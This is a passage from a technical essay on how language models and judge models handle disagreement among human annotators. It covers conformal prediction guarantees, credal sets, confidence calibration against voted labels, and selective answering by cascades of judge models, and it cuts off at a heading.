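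The most sobering results are for irony, where the best system's distance of 0.422 means that its predicted share of "ironic" was off by 21 points on average, compared with 26 for the constant guess. On the individual task, only the winning team did significantly better than the constant guess. Sampling noise accounts for some of the error. If the population is evenly split on an item, a system that predicts 50% will still be off by 19 points on average when scored against five annotators. A system can beat that figure only if it has information about those particular annotators.

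Knowing the annotators helped. The top three teams overall predicted each annotator's labels first and then combined them. The winning system, Opt-ICL, gave a language model as many of an annotator's past labels as would fit in the prompt. Leonardelli and colleagues report that these examples improved results a lot, while demographic details made almost no difference. But another team, which fine-tuned a smaller model, found nationality and ethnicity useful.

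The much better scores on the two small datasets warrant some caution because the leading systems there also used the annotators' written explanations, and each test set had only 50 items. In all four datasets, every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data. The contest therefore measured how well systems predict people whose earlier answers they have seen, which is easier than predicting the opinions of members of the public whose answers they have not seen.

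### Do language models know when people disagree?

Ignatev and colleagues, who came second in the contest, gave language models ten past labels from each annotator. The models imitated individual habits well, including the tendency to choose 0. But they often predicted that everyone would agree on items that looked straightforward but in fact divided the annotators. In one, someone recalls when a few small coins would last a day, and the reply is "How old are you?" More than half the annotators thought this was ironic, though there was no obvious reason in the first message to expect irony.

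The same tendency appears in moral judgments. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, with an average of 32 verdicts on each. The researchers put every dilemma to each model as many times as people had judged it, then compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts. OpenAI's models, the best of the ten tested, were off by about 25 percentage points on average. A panel that mixed all the models was off by 22.

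These averages are worse than they sound. Because the dilemmas are spread almost uniformly from an even split to full consensus, a rule that always predicted 50% would also be off by about 25 points, as would a rule that always predicted that everyone shares the majority's view. The models behaved more like the second rule. They did well where people agreed, but near an even split the OpenAI models were off by 34 points, often because they gave the same verdict, usually "acceptable", nearly every time.

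Some of the gap may have come from the study's design. Commenters judged the original posts, but the models judged retellings that GPT-4o-mini wrote to disguise the source. Those retellings may have left out details that mattered to the commenters. The models, which included o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old now.

People and models also gave different reasons. Russo and colleagues sorted the values that people and models mentioned into 60 categories. The ten most common categories made up 82% of the models' mentions and 35% of people's. The researchers then told the models which values to apply, choosing them at random according to how often people had mentioned them on similar topics. This reduced the average gap from 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 on the most divisive dilemmas. Always predicting 50% on those dilemmas would also be off by only about 5 points. The drop in the overall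 average is therefore better evidence, although the value frequencies came from the same set of comments used for testing.

A test of somewhat newer models found a similar pattern for emotions. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took 2,000 Reddit comments, each labelled by three to five people using 28 categories such as gratitude and annoyance. They asked GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two small open models to label each comment 40 times. They measured the distance between the distributions of human and model labels on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

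The average distance was between 0.45 and 0.59, and for all four models it grew as annotators disagreed more. The models' uncertainty correlated only weakly with people's, at 0.20 to 0.24. RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model, did better after training on the dataset's own labels, with a distance of 0.30 and a correlation of 0.47, though its training data may have included some of the 2,000 comments. The four language models did best on emotions with telltale words, such as "thank" for gratitude, and worst on those that depend on context, such as approval.

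The gap widens partly because the samples are small. Three to five annotators give only a rough estimate of a distribution over 28 categories, and the estimate is roughest where they disagree, so even a perfect model would seem to do worse there. But small samples don't explain why the language models were at least 0.31 away from people on comments where every annotator agreed, when RoBERTa was only 0.10 away.

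Repeated answers from one model are also an odd substitute for answers from many people. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, brought the distributions closer together, but the added variety doesn't reflect anyone's point of view. Inoshita and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the repeated answers only as an estimate of the model's uncertainty.

### When one person would accept two answers

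An annotator may think that "permissible" and "wrong" are both reasonable answers to the care-home question, depending on how one reads it, and pick one only because the form requires it. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy and study its effect on judge models, which are language models that rate the output of other AI systems in place of people. Developers usually validate a judge by checking how often it agrees with human ratings, which they usually collect by forced choice, with one answer per person. The alternative is a response set, in which each person marks every answer they consider reasonable.

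Suppose raters must choose one label for a comment, and 30% choose "toxic" while 70% choose "not toxic". If all of them reject the other label, 30% think "toxic" is reasonable. But if three in ten of those who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic", the share is 30% + 0.3 × 70% = 51%. A moderator who removes comments when at least half of raters think "toxic" is reasonable should keep the comment in the first case and remove it in the second, even though the forced-choice data are identical. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the sets of answers raters find reasonable from forced choices alone unless the instructions specify what to do when several answers seem right.

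This matters for choosing a judge because models and people may choose differently when more than one answer seems reasonable. Two raters who both find "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable will seem to disagree if one habitually picks the first and the other the second. A judge can also match people's forced choices while disagreeing with them about which answers are reasonable. On one toxic-comment task, standard validation ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small second to last, but Mistral Small ranked first when measured against response sets. Across 11 tasks and nine models, standard validation picked judges that performed up to 31% worse than those picked with response sets.

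The 31% depends on an assumption about how often people find more than one answer reasonable. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated the human response sets, varying how often a rater who chose one answer would also have accepted the other. They took the range from the models' behaviour, which differed widely. If people rarely see two answers as reasonable, the standard method does less harm, though some of its measures still led to a poor choice of judge.

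Their first recommendation is to add an option such as "maybe", with instructions to choose it whenever both answers seem reasonable. If that isn't possible, they suggest collecting response sets, which may take raters more effort. Developers who already have forced-choice data can ask raters for both a forced choice and a response set on a small sample of the items. In the simulations, 100 such paired ratings were enough to choose judges almost as well as with complete response sets.

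## What is guaranteed when the labels are people's judgments?

A developer who treats labels as people's judgments rather than moral truths still has to decide which judgments the guarantee is about. It could be about the answer most people would give to the care-home question, the answer one randomly chosen person would give, or the share of people who would give each answer. The same set of annotations can support all three guarantees, but the three guarantees lead to very different outputs.

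### When every question splits 60/40

Suppose every question is yes-or-no and splits the reference population (the people whose judgments define success) 60% to 40%. The majority says yes to some questions and no to others. The model is as good as possible, so it always gives the majority's answer a probability of 0.6 and the other answer 0.4. The developer chooses an error limit of 10%.

If a large panel votes on each calibration question, the voted label is always the majority's answer. Its nonconformity score is always 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the threshold is 0.4 and every prediction set contains only the majority's answer. The sets therefore contain the voted label on every question, more often than the 90% the developer asked for, but each set contains the answer of only 60% of people.

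To cover 90% of individual judgments, the system must return both answers on some share s of the questions, where it covers everyone. On the rest it can return one answer, which covers 60%. So

s + 0.6 × (1 − s) = 0.9, which gives s = 0.75.

The system has to return both answers on three questions in four. (Because so many scores tie here, the standard procedure would return both answers every time. Hitting 90% exactly means breaking the ties at random.)

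Smaller panels can increase coverage of individual judgments. With five voters per question, the vote goes to the minority's answer 32% of the time, so voted labels are harder to predict. To cover 90% of them, the prediction sets must include both answers on about 68% of questions, and the sets then happen to cover 87% of individual judgments. If a developer pays for larger panels to measure the majority more accurately, coverage of individual judgments falls to 60%.

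### Covering one person's label

Stutz and colleagues distinguish the two quantities in this example. Voted coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the voted label. Aggregated coverage is the probability that it contains a label drawn from the annotators' label distribution. If λ_y(X) is the share of annotators who chose answer y for question X, then

aggregated coverage = E[ sum of λ_y(X) over all answers y in C(X) ],

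which is the share of annotators' judgments that a set contains, averaged over questions.

The shares are easy to calculate when each annotator picks one answer. But doctors often rank several possible diagnoses. Stutz and colleagues give the top diagnosis a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on, then rescale the weights to sum to 1. They don't argue that this is the best rule. A different rule would produce a different label distribution, and the guarantee would then apply to that distribution.

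Their method, Monte Carlo conformal prediction, replaces the vote with random draws:

1. For each of the n calibration questions, draw m labels from its label distribution. If annotators split seven to three, each draw gives "permissible" with a probability of 0.7.
2. Compute the nonconformity score of every drawn label, which gives m × n scores.
3. Set the threshold at nearly the same relative rank as before, and build prediction sets in the usual way. With 99 questions, ten draws each and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 900th smallest of the 990 scores.

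When each calibration question is labeled by one randomly chosen annotator and the new question is labeled the same way, the cases are exchangeable. Ordinary split conformal prediction, using these labels instead of the result of a vote, therefore guarantees aggregated coverage of at least 1 − α, and no new proof is needed.

Using one randomly chosen annotator's judgment as the label also works with very few annotators, whereas a majority vote needs a large panel. If the annotators are a random sample of the reference population, then one picked at random from them is a random member of that population, whatever the panel's size. For this purpose, a developer with a budget of 1,000 judgments would therefore do better to collect one on each of 1,000 questions than ten on each of 100.

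The guarantee applies to the label of a randomly chosen person, so the sets can meet it on average while leaving out the same minority's labels every time. To promise 90% coverage of one particular annotator's labels, a developer would have to calibrate on that annotator's labels alone, and would need a few hundred of them. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), a study of content moderation, computes a separate score for each combination of model, annotator and item, but uses the scores to diagnose which annotators a model tends to diverge from, not to guarantee coverage.

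### Why extra draws weaken the proof

Two developers who each draw one label per question from identical annotations could, by chance, get different labels and end up with different thresholds. On artificial data, Stutz and colleagues found that drawing more labels per question made coverage vary less, especially when the calibration set was small.

But with ten draws, each calibration question appears ten times and the new question only once, so the cases are no longer exchangeable. The proof therefore splits the draws into ten calibration sets, the first containing the first draw for every question, the second containing the second draw, and so on. Each set gives every candidate answer a p-value, which is the share of n + 1 scores (the n calibration scores and the candidate's own) that are at least as large as the candidate's. For the new question's actual label, each p-value is α or less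 with probability at most α. Averaging the ten p-values and keeping every answer whose average is above α gives the same prediction sets as the pooled threshold.

An average of p-values may not be a valid p-value. For example, two p-values could each be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, with the second equal to 0.2 minus the first whenever the first is below 0.2, and equal to the first otherwise. Each is below 0.1 a tenth of the time, but their average is exactly 0.1 a fifth of the time. At α = 0.1, the set would therefore miss the label a fifth of the time, twice as often as intended.

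The error rate can be at most twice the limit α. Define g(p) as 2 − p/α, or zero if that is negative. This function is convex, so whenever the average p-value is α or less, the average of the g values is at least 1. For any valid p-value, the expected value of g is at most 2α, so the average of the g values also has an expected value of at most 2α. Since that average is never negative, it reaches 1 with a probability of at most 2α. Coverage is therefore at least 1 − 2α, or 80% for an error limit of 10%.

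Coverage in their experiments averaged close to 1 − α. This is expected because all ten p-values come from the same calibration questions and the same new case, so they tend to rise and fall together instead of offsetting each other as in the example. A developer who needs guaranteed coverage of 90% can set α to 5% and accept larger sets.

Stutz and colleagues also offer a version with a tighter proof, which needs an extra split of the calibration data. It computes average p-values from one part, as before. For each question in the other part, it draws a single label and records that label's average p-value. This shows how often real labels get averages as low as a given candidate's, so there is no need to assume the worst case. Because the estimate comes from a finite number of questions, k, the procedure adds a safety margin of

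√(ln(2/δ) / 2k),

where δ is the tolerated chance that the margin is too small. Aggregated coverage is then at least (1 − α)(1 − δ), provided that the data are i.i.d. With α at 10% and δ at 1%, that is 89.1%.

This margin is large when data are scarce. With 500 questions in the second part, it is about 7 percentage points, so the system can drop an answer only if fewer than about 3% of real labels score as badly as that answer. With fewer than 265 questions, the margin is larger than α, so every set contains every answer.

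*Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* had too little data for the extra split, so it used the largest p-value instead of the average. The prediction set then includes an answer if at least one of the separate calibration sets would include it. Each calibration set alone gives coverage of 1 − α, so combining them gives at least that coverage but makes the prediction sets larger.

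### What voting cost in dermatology

Stutz and colleagues tested this on photographs of skin conditions, with 1,949 cases, 419 possible conditions and ranked diagnoses from several dermatologists for each case. The voted label was the condition with the most weight. They aimed for coverage of about 73% because the classifier's top three guesses included the voted label 72.6% of the time.

Calibrating on voted labels gave the intended voted coverage, but aggregated coverage fell about 10 points short on average and was only 62% on one split. The Monte Carlo method with ten draws per case removed this shortfall, and the average set grew from 2.66 conditions to 4.57. The added conditions can matter a great deal to a patient, because the smaller sets could leave out melanoma even when dermatologists had listed it.

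Both methods used the same scores and differed only in the threshold. The Monte Carlo threshold makes it easier for any condition to enter a set, and voted coverage rose along with aggregated coverage. A developer could have obtained the same sets from voted labels by setting a stricter error limit, but would have needed the separate diagnoses to know how strict to make it.

Aggregated coverage is still an average over questions, so it can be high even if the system never shows users that people disagree. Suppose annotators are unanimous on 80% of questions and split 60/40 on the rest. Sets that contain only the majority's answer cover 80% + 0.6 × 20% = 92% of judgments, which meets a 90% guarantee even though no user ever sees a minority's answer. Stutz and colleagues saw something similar when they tried the method on images of up to two overlapping digits. The sets reached the 90% target,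 but some included only one of the two digits.

Even the Monte Carlo method gives no guarantee about the true label distribution. Stutz and colleagues call providing one "an impossible task" without labels drawn from that distribution, and describe coverage of the experts' combined opinions as the best one can hope for. This is a serious limitation for skin conditions, because only invasive tests could establish what many of the patients had. If dermatologists share a misconception, a prediction set can cover their opinions well while often missing the actual disease.

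The limitation is less severe for the care-home question if the developer only wants to promise agreement with people. The "true distribution" is then the spread of judgments in the reference population, and the label of a randomly chosen member is a draw from it. The developer has to defend the claim that the annotators were a random sample of that population, which is difficult but possible. The limitation applies in full if the developer wants to promise correct answers about whether moving the mother is actually wrong, as it does for disputed facts on which the labels are only noisy evidence of the truth.

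### Confidence calibrated on votes

An assistant can also express uncertainty by giving one answer and a level of confidence. Its confidence is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Developers usually check this against majority-vote labels. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* that this makes models overconfident where annotators disagree. If annotators split 70/30, the majority's answer always matches the majority-vote label, so a model calibrated on those labels should be 100% confident in it, even though a randomly chosen annotator would disagree 30% of the time.

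The usual correction is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a number T to lower its confidence (T above 1) or raise it (T below 1). Tao and colleagues tried it on artificial data with three groups of items, one of which split annotators 70/30. Measured against votes, calibrating on votes cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 3.25 to 1.11 percentage points. Measured against individual labels, the gap grew from 6.26 to 9.64 points, which a developer who looked only at the votes would have missed.

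They also prove that this pattern is expected under some simplifying assumptions. When a model is already more confident than the annotators' split warrants, voted labels always favor a lower T than individual labels do. The resulting error grows with disagreement, provided the model's confidence doesn't fall as annotators become more divided. This second result wouldn't apply to a model that could recognize divisive questions and was less confident on them.

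Real annotations gave similar results. ChaosNLI is a collection of sentence pairs for which 100 people each judged whether one sentence follows from the other. Two language models calibrated on votes had gaps of 10.6 and 11.6 points against individual labels, compared with 3.2 and 3.5 when calibrated on the annotators' distributions. More flexible methods fitted to the votes did slightly worse than temperature scaling, which suggests that the problem was the votes rather than the method. On small photographs, where people disagree much less, the same change reduced one model's gap from 4.3 points to 1.5. Tao and colleagues also saw improvements on two medical datasets, but with simulated annotators.

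One randomly chosen label per item worked as well as all 100. This fits the earlier point about single draws. A developer who wants to match a random person's judgment mainly has to avoid merging the labels.

For developers who have only votes, Tao and colleagues propose a rough correction that uses the model's average doubt about the voted answer to estimate how much annotators disagree. It reduced the gap in every test, by 9% to 77%. But it applies the same correction to every question, so it can't show which questions divide people. None of these methods has a guarantee like the conformal one; the evidence for them is averages measured on test data.

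### Later uses of the Monte Carlo method

Researchers have since applied Monte Carlo conformal prediction to heart scans, web images, galaxies and peer review. The results depend heavily on how annotators behave and how good the model is.

In the radio galaxy study, eight astronomers sorted 1,256 images into three classes. Including the dataset's original labels, each image had an average of 4.7 labels. Several astronomers said they chose one class whenever an image was too blurry to tell. Blurry images therefore received similar or unanimous labels, and the method treated them as clear. The guarantee still applied to the labels, but the sets may have been too small to reflect the astronomers' doubts. The same could happen with the care-home question if annotators who can't decide tend to choose "permissible" as the less judgmental answer. The study suggests asking annotators how confident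 they are and weighting their labels accordingly.

In the same study, almost every set contained one class at a coverage target of 84%, but many contained two or three at 85%. The calibration set was small, and the astronomers' default had given many doubtful images nearly identical scores, so a slightly higher threshold added many answers to the sets at once. A developer could therefore present the same galaxies as mostly clear or mostly ambiguous by moving the target one percentage point.

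Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, studied tasks closer to giving advice. They predicted the scores that reviewers give to scientific papers and the strategies that tutors choose when a student makes a mistake. With a 5% error limit, the average prediction set contained 47% of the possible scores on one collection of reviews and 64% on another. For tutoring, it contained 77% of the strategies. A set containing almost two-thirds of the possible scores gives an author little information about how a paper will be scored.

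Sets that wide can also make a system's responses worse. Daheim and Gurevych compared two ways for a system to choose what to say to a student. Choosing the response with the best average value across likely strategies raised a quality score from 0.858 to 0.892. Choosing the response that did best under the least favourable strategy in the prediction set lowered it to 0.809. More than half of the sets included "generic" (saying something vague) and "telling" (giving away the solution), and the second method chose responses to suit those strategies.

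The researchers had one label per item in the tutoring data, so they used standard conformal prediction there and called for datasets with several labels per item to show which situations tutors disagree about. But several labels aren't needed for a guarantee, because a single unmerged label per item is enough to support one about what a similar tutor would choose.

### Covering the whole distribution

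Users can learn how many people hold each view only if the output describes the label distribution itself, since a vote or a random person's label doesn't include this information. Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors*, use conformal prediction to build sets of candidate probability distributions, called credal sets, that contain the annotators' distribution with a chosen probability.

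Each calibration item is now a question paired with its whole label distribution λ. The model predicts a distribution g(x), and the nonconformity score is the distance between the two. One option is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and observed shares. The threshold q is at the same rank as in ordinary conformal prediction, and the credal set contains every distribution that is less than q away from the prediction. If the calibration items and the new one are exchangeable,

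P(λ is in the credal set) ≥ 1 − α.

The proof is the same as before, because it never required a label to be a single answer.

For a yes-or-no question, the distance is the gap between the predicted and observed share of yes answers, and the credal set is a range around the predicted share. With 99 calibration questions and an error limit of 10%, the range extends above and below the prediction by the 90th smallest gap. If that gap is 10 percentage points and the model predicts that 65% would approve of the move, the output is "55–75% would approve".

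With this score, every band is equally wide unless it runs into 0% or 100%, so the width doesn't show how reliable the model's prediction is for a particular question. Javanmardi and colleagues also tried a model that estimates how likely each possible distribution is, which lets the width vary. They tested five scores on ChaosNLI, with 500 items for calibration and 500 for testing, and average coverage met or exceeded the target. The sets are hard to compute or describe when there are many possible answers, because no formula gives their shape. For three answers, they had to check nearly 20,000 candidate distributions.

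*Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification* (2024) shows in general form how to turn a band into a prediction set. The set includes enough answers to cover 90% of people under every distribution in the band. If the band is 92–98% in favour, "yes" is enough, but a band of 55–75% requires both answers. If the band contains the true distribution 90% of the time, the sets cover a random person's label at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. A prediction set can't be turned into a band, because it doesn't include the share of people who chose each answer.

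Having few annotators is a much bigger problem here than for a random person's label, because the calibration data contain shares from panels, which include sampling noise. Suppose again that the population always splits 60/40, the model predicts this perfectly, and there are plenty of calibration questions. With one annotator per question, every observed share is 0% or 100%. The predicted and observed shares differ by 60 points on 40% of questions, so the threshold is 60 points and the band for a question with a 60% yes share runs from 0% to 100%. With five annotators the band is 20–100%, and with 100 it is 52–68%. The model is exactly right in all three cases, so the band's width comes entirely from the size of the panel.

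These bands are valid, but their guarantee applies to the share in another panel of the same size. They will usually contain the population's share too, because noise in the calibration data makes them wider than necessary. Javanmardi and colleagues checked this using artificial data with known true distributions. With 1, 5, 10 or 100 simulated annotators per item, the sets covered the true distribution at the target rate in almost every setting, and they shrank as annotators were added.

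Proving it requires assuming a limit on the noise. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − δ, replacing the population's shares with the panel's changes the score by less than ε. Their theorem then requires calibrating with a stricter error limit of (α − δ)/(1 − δ) and adding ε to the threshold. With α at 10% and δ at 5%, the stricter limit is about 5.3%. For a question that divides people evenly, ε is then about 10 points for a panel of 100. In a panel of five, all five agree in one case out of 16, which is more than the 5% that δ allows, so ε is more than 50 points and the band excludes nothing.

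Small panels distort other measures of disagreement too. One is entropy, a standard measure of how spread out labels are. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) criticizes earlier work for ignoring the bias in entropy estimates based on a few annotations. With only one annotator, the estimate is always zero, as if everyone agreed.

*Structured Credal Learning* (Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2026) also builds a credal set, directly from named annotators, and shows that, for a fixed mix of questions, the size of the set equals the disagreement rate between the two annotators who differ most. This rate is easy to measure and explain, but it describes a particular panel and gives no conformal coverage guarantee for a new question.

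### What "both answers" and "55–75%" tell a user

If the assistant answers the care-home question with both "permissible" and "wrong", the user can't tell from the size of this prediction set whether people are divided or the model failed to predict a judgment that nearly everyone shares. In the radio galaxy study, the correlation between set size and the annotators' disagreement was only 0.30. Even when people do disagree, the set looks the same whether they split 50/50 or 85/15.

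A single answer can mislead more. In the 60/40 example, a system that covers 90% of judgments returns one answer on a quarter of the questions. Random tie-breaking selects these questions, which divide people exactly as much as the others. A user who sees only "permissible" would probably think the question is settled, even though 40% of people would answer "wrong". The developer can prevent this only by saying that the 90% is an average over questions.

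The range "55–75% would approve" is more informative. It shows the brother who wants to move his mother that most people like the annotators would probably agree with him, and shows his sister that at least a quarter would probably agree with her. The midpoint, 65%, is not the probability that he is right. The range also leaves out people's reasons, so the siblings can't learn from it whether those who approve were thinking of a mother like theirs.

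The misses that a 90% guarantee allows could all fall on closely divided questions, where users most need the bands to be reliable. This is a realistic worry because the language models that Russo and colleagues tested did worst on evenly split dilemmas.

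## Can a system keep its promise by answering only where people agree?

A developer can let an assistant decline questions when it is unsure and apply the error limit only to the questions it answers. The share of questions it answers is its answer rate, which papers on this technique call "coverage".

The best-known guarantee of this kind concerns judge models. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, asked language models which of two texts people would prefer, for instance which of two summaries of a Reddit post. The judge attaches a confidence c(x) to its verdict on item x and answers only if c(x) is at least λ, a threshold that the developer sets by calibration. The promise is

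P(verdict matches the human label | c(x) ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α.

This must hold with probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets, as in the stricter version of the conformal guarantee.

### Setting the threshold

Suppose the judge answers n calibration items at some threshold and disagrees with the human label on k of them. The observed disagreement rate, k/n, may be below the true rate by chance, so an exact binomial bound uses the highest true rate R at which the probability of k or fewer disagreements is at least δ.

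With no disagreements, that probability is (1 − R)ⁿ, so the bound is 1 − δ^(1/n). At δ = 0.1, the developer needs 22 answered items without a disagreement to certify a rate below 10%, since 22 items give a bound of 9.9% and 21 give 10.4%. With one disagreement, the developer needs 38 answered items.

A developer who calculated this bound at hundreds of thresholds and kept the most generous one that passed would be giving luck hundreds of chances. Jung and colleagues avoid this with fixed-sequence testing, a method from clinical trials. They start at the strictest threshold, lower it step by step, stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed. The result can be a bad threshold, with a true disagreement rate above α, only if the first bad threshold in the sequence passed its test. The chance of that is at most δ, however many thresholds there are. (The sequence has to start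 at a threshold where the judge answers enough items, because with fewer than 22 even a perfect record fails.)

### Simulated annotators and a cascade of judges

The guarantee holds for any measure of confidence, but a judge with a poor measure can answer few questions. Jung and colleagues found that models overestimated how often people would agree with them. On a benchmark of chatbot replies, the gap between GPT-4-turbo's confidence and its agreement with people averaged 22 percentage points.

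Their remedy, called simulated annotators, prompts the model five times, each time with five examples of a different annotator's preferences, and averages the resulting probabilities. If the simulated annotators disagree, the average moves toward 50%. This reduced the gap to 9.5 points. But when the researchers replaced the preferences in the examples with coin tosses, the gap still fell to 11.3 points, so most of the improvement came from something other than imitating real people.

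To save money, the developer arranges three judges in a cascade. The cheapest judge sees each item first and passes it to the next judge if its own confidence is too low. The developer calibrates each judge on the items the earlier judges passed along, using a failure probability of δ/3. The cascade's disagreement rate is a weighted average of the three judges' rates, so it can exceed α only if at least one judge's rate does, and the chance of that is at most δ.

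The judges were Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, which newer models have since overtaken. On TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with competing summaries, the researchers set a target of 90% agreement with δ = 0.1 and 500 calibration items. The cascade answered 55.7% of items and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4-turbo alone, with a threshold chosen from its observed agreement instead of the binomial bound, answered 57.7% but met the target in only 47.5% of splits.

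The "human label" on TL;DR is the majority's preference. In one example, an 18-year-old asks how to choose a first credit card, and annotators split 60/40 over two summaries of the post. Mistral-7B chose the summary that the 60% preferred, which counted as agreement with human preference. In another dataset, of real conversations with chatbots, each item had only one person's preference, so the same formula guaranteed agreement with an individual rather than with a majority.

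The choice of people can matter even more. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from two panels. The scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts' ratings, depending on which quality was being rated, and at 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers' ratings. Making the judge 64 times larger increased its agreement with the experts but not with the crowdworkers.

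### What later judges assume

Later researchers have made these promises easier to meet or extended them to new tasks. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) make a promise that holds only on average over calibration sets. Their rule accepts a threshold if the number of disagreements plus one is at most α times the number of answered items. At α = 0.1, ten answered items without a disagreement are enough, compared with 22 for the exact bound. In tests, the average disagreement rate was between 9.7% and 9.9%. They left out ties and treated one human preference per item as the truth.

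*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had judges choose among up to 20 candidates. With more candidates, high confidence became a less reliable sign of agreement, and the earlier method met its target in 50% of runs with 20 candidates, down from 82% with five. In theory, less reliable confidence should have lowered only the answer rate, because the argument for fixed-sequence testing doesn't depend on agreement rising with confidence, so the failures probably have some further cause. The paper's own method uses conformal prediction to shortlist candidates, then picks one or declines to answer. It met the target in at least 91% of runs, but it assumes that each item has exactly one answer that humans consider best. A contested question violates that assumption if people rank good replies differently.

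For factual questions, an unsure judge can look for evidence before it declines to answer. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), Badshah, Emami and Sajjad have the judge search the web and try again, with one confidence threshold before the search and another after it. The main version picks the best of many threshold pairs without correcting for the number it tried, so the chosen pair may look good by luck. Only the stricter version corrects for this. A search could find what care homes cost, but it couldn't settle how much weight the brother and sister should give their mother's wishes.

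More capable judges have not clearly done better. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on three benchmarks where people had rated code or text about code, and found no consistent improvement over older judges. The older judges sometimes seemed to beat people on contested items, at least partly because the usual comparison scores the judge against the panel's median rating but scores people against each other's individual ratings, which are noisier. When He and colleagues scored people against the median of their fellow raters, GPT-4's apparent advantage on one task shrank. On another task, a human rater put in the judge's place showed the same advantage as the model.

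### Keeping the promise by declining

Suppose a developer has 1,000 questions, of which 700 are settled and 300 are contested. The system's answers match the human label on 98% of the settled questions and 55% of the contested ones. If it answers everything, it matches on 686 + 165 = 851 questions, or 85.1%, and misses a 90% target. If it answers only the settled questions, it matches on 98% and meets the target. Its answers are no better than before, but it has declined the 300 questions on which people disagree, including the one about the care home.

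The promise also doesn't require the system to decline all 300 contested questions. It could answer every settled question and 160 of the contested ones, and match the label on 774 of 860, which is exactly 90%, though a real calibration would need some margin. A user who asked one of those 160 questions would get an answer with only a 55% chance of matching the label, despite the system's 90% guarantee.

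If the system's confidence were unrelated to whether its answers match people's, about 85% would match at every threshold. No threshold would be likely to pass, so the system would almost always answer nothing. To answer a useful share of questions, the system therefore needs to have lower confidence on those where it is likely to disagree with people.

### Recognizing contested questions

Jung and colleagues collected three to five new judgments on each of 600 chatbot comparisons. On average, 90.2% of annotators sided with the majority on items that the cascade answered, and 81.5% on items that it declined. The cascade therefore declined more of the disputed items, but people mostly agreed about many of the items it declined. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) also reports that a judge model did better where people agreed more, scoring 0.80 where three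 or four of five annotators gave the same label and 0.755 where only two did.

*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, October 2026) reports a less encouraging result. The audit used 142,658 online comments to test a cheap commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. The dataset records the share of raters who called each comment toxic, which shows how much they disagreed. The model's confidence was essentially uncorrelated with that disagreement (−0.04). When used to pick out the most disputed quarter of comments, the model's confidence scored 0.46, while guessing scores 0.5. For example, the model gave "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain" a 96% probability of being toxic, while 59% of raters called it toxic.

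Yadav also asked the model six narrower questions about each comment, such as whether it contained a threat, an insult or an attack on someone's identity. People tended to disagree more about a comment when these answers were closer to 50% on average. This measure had a correlation of 0.60 with disagreement and a score of 0.75.

The advantage was much smaller in other tests. On 435 comments that several models scored, the sub-questions raised this model's score from 0.56 to 0.61. Perspective, a Google toxicity classifier trained on the same dataset, scored 0.75 using its own confidence and lower using sub-questions. On hate speech from another platform, the sub-questions scored 0.52, barely better than guessing. Questions about sarcasm, coded language and personal targets also scored 0.52 on the original comments. The method seems to work only if the developer already knows what people disagree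 about.

This approach may also fail when people agree on every part of a question but weigh the parts differently. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people compared pairs of responses in 21 cases chosen because raters disagreed. Their agreement was 57.6% on which response was better overall but 92.8% on separate attributes of the responses. Averages like this can hide disputes over important attributes. Among model judges that picked different winners, agreement on factual accuracy was only 64.2%. The brother and sister might agree that a care home is safer and that their mother doesn't want to go, but disagree about which matters more. A system that checked for disagreement only on those two points would find none and treat the care-home question as settled.

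### Disagreement and costly mistakes

A system that passes difficult cases to a person, which is called escalation, may instead be trying to avoid serious mistakes. Yadav found that this aim requires a different signal.

In the audit's main example, leaving up a toxic comment costs 5, removing a harmless one costs 1 and human review costs 0.5. Yadav treats the share of raters who call a comment toxic as the probability that it is toxic. If raters split evenly, removing the comment has an expected cost of 0.5, the same as review, so review saves nothing. If only one rater in six calls it toxic, leaving it up and removing it each have an expected cost of 0.83, and review saves 0.33. With these costs, which are themselves value judgments, review saves most on comments that five raters in six consider harmless.

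Escalating the comments on which the model was least confident therefore reduced costs, while using the sub-questions to choose comments worked about as well as choosing at random. Confidence worked partly by coincidence. The model exaggerated toxicity so much that when it gave a probability of 50%, only about 24% of raters called the comment toxic, which is fairly close to one in six. Once Yadav corrected the probabilities, escalating the comments nearest 50% was slightly worse than choosing at random. A developer with well-calibrated probabilities can avoid the problem by calculating the expected cost of each action directly.

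### Putting bounds on disagreement

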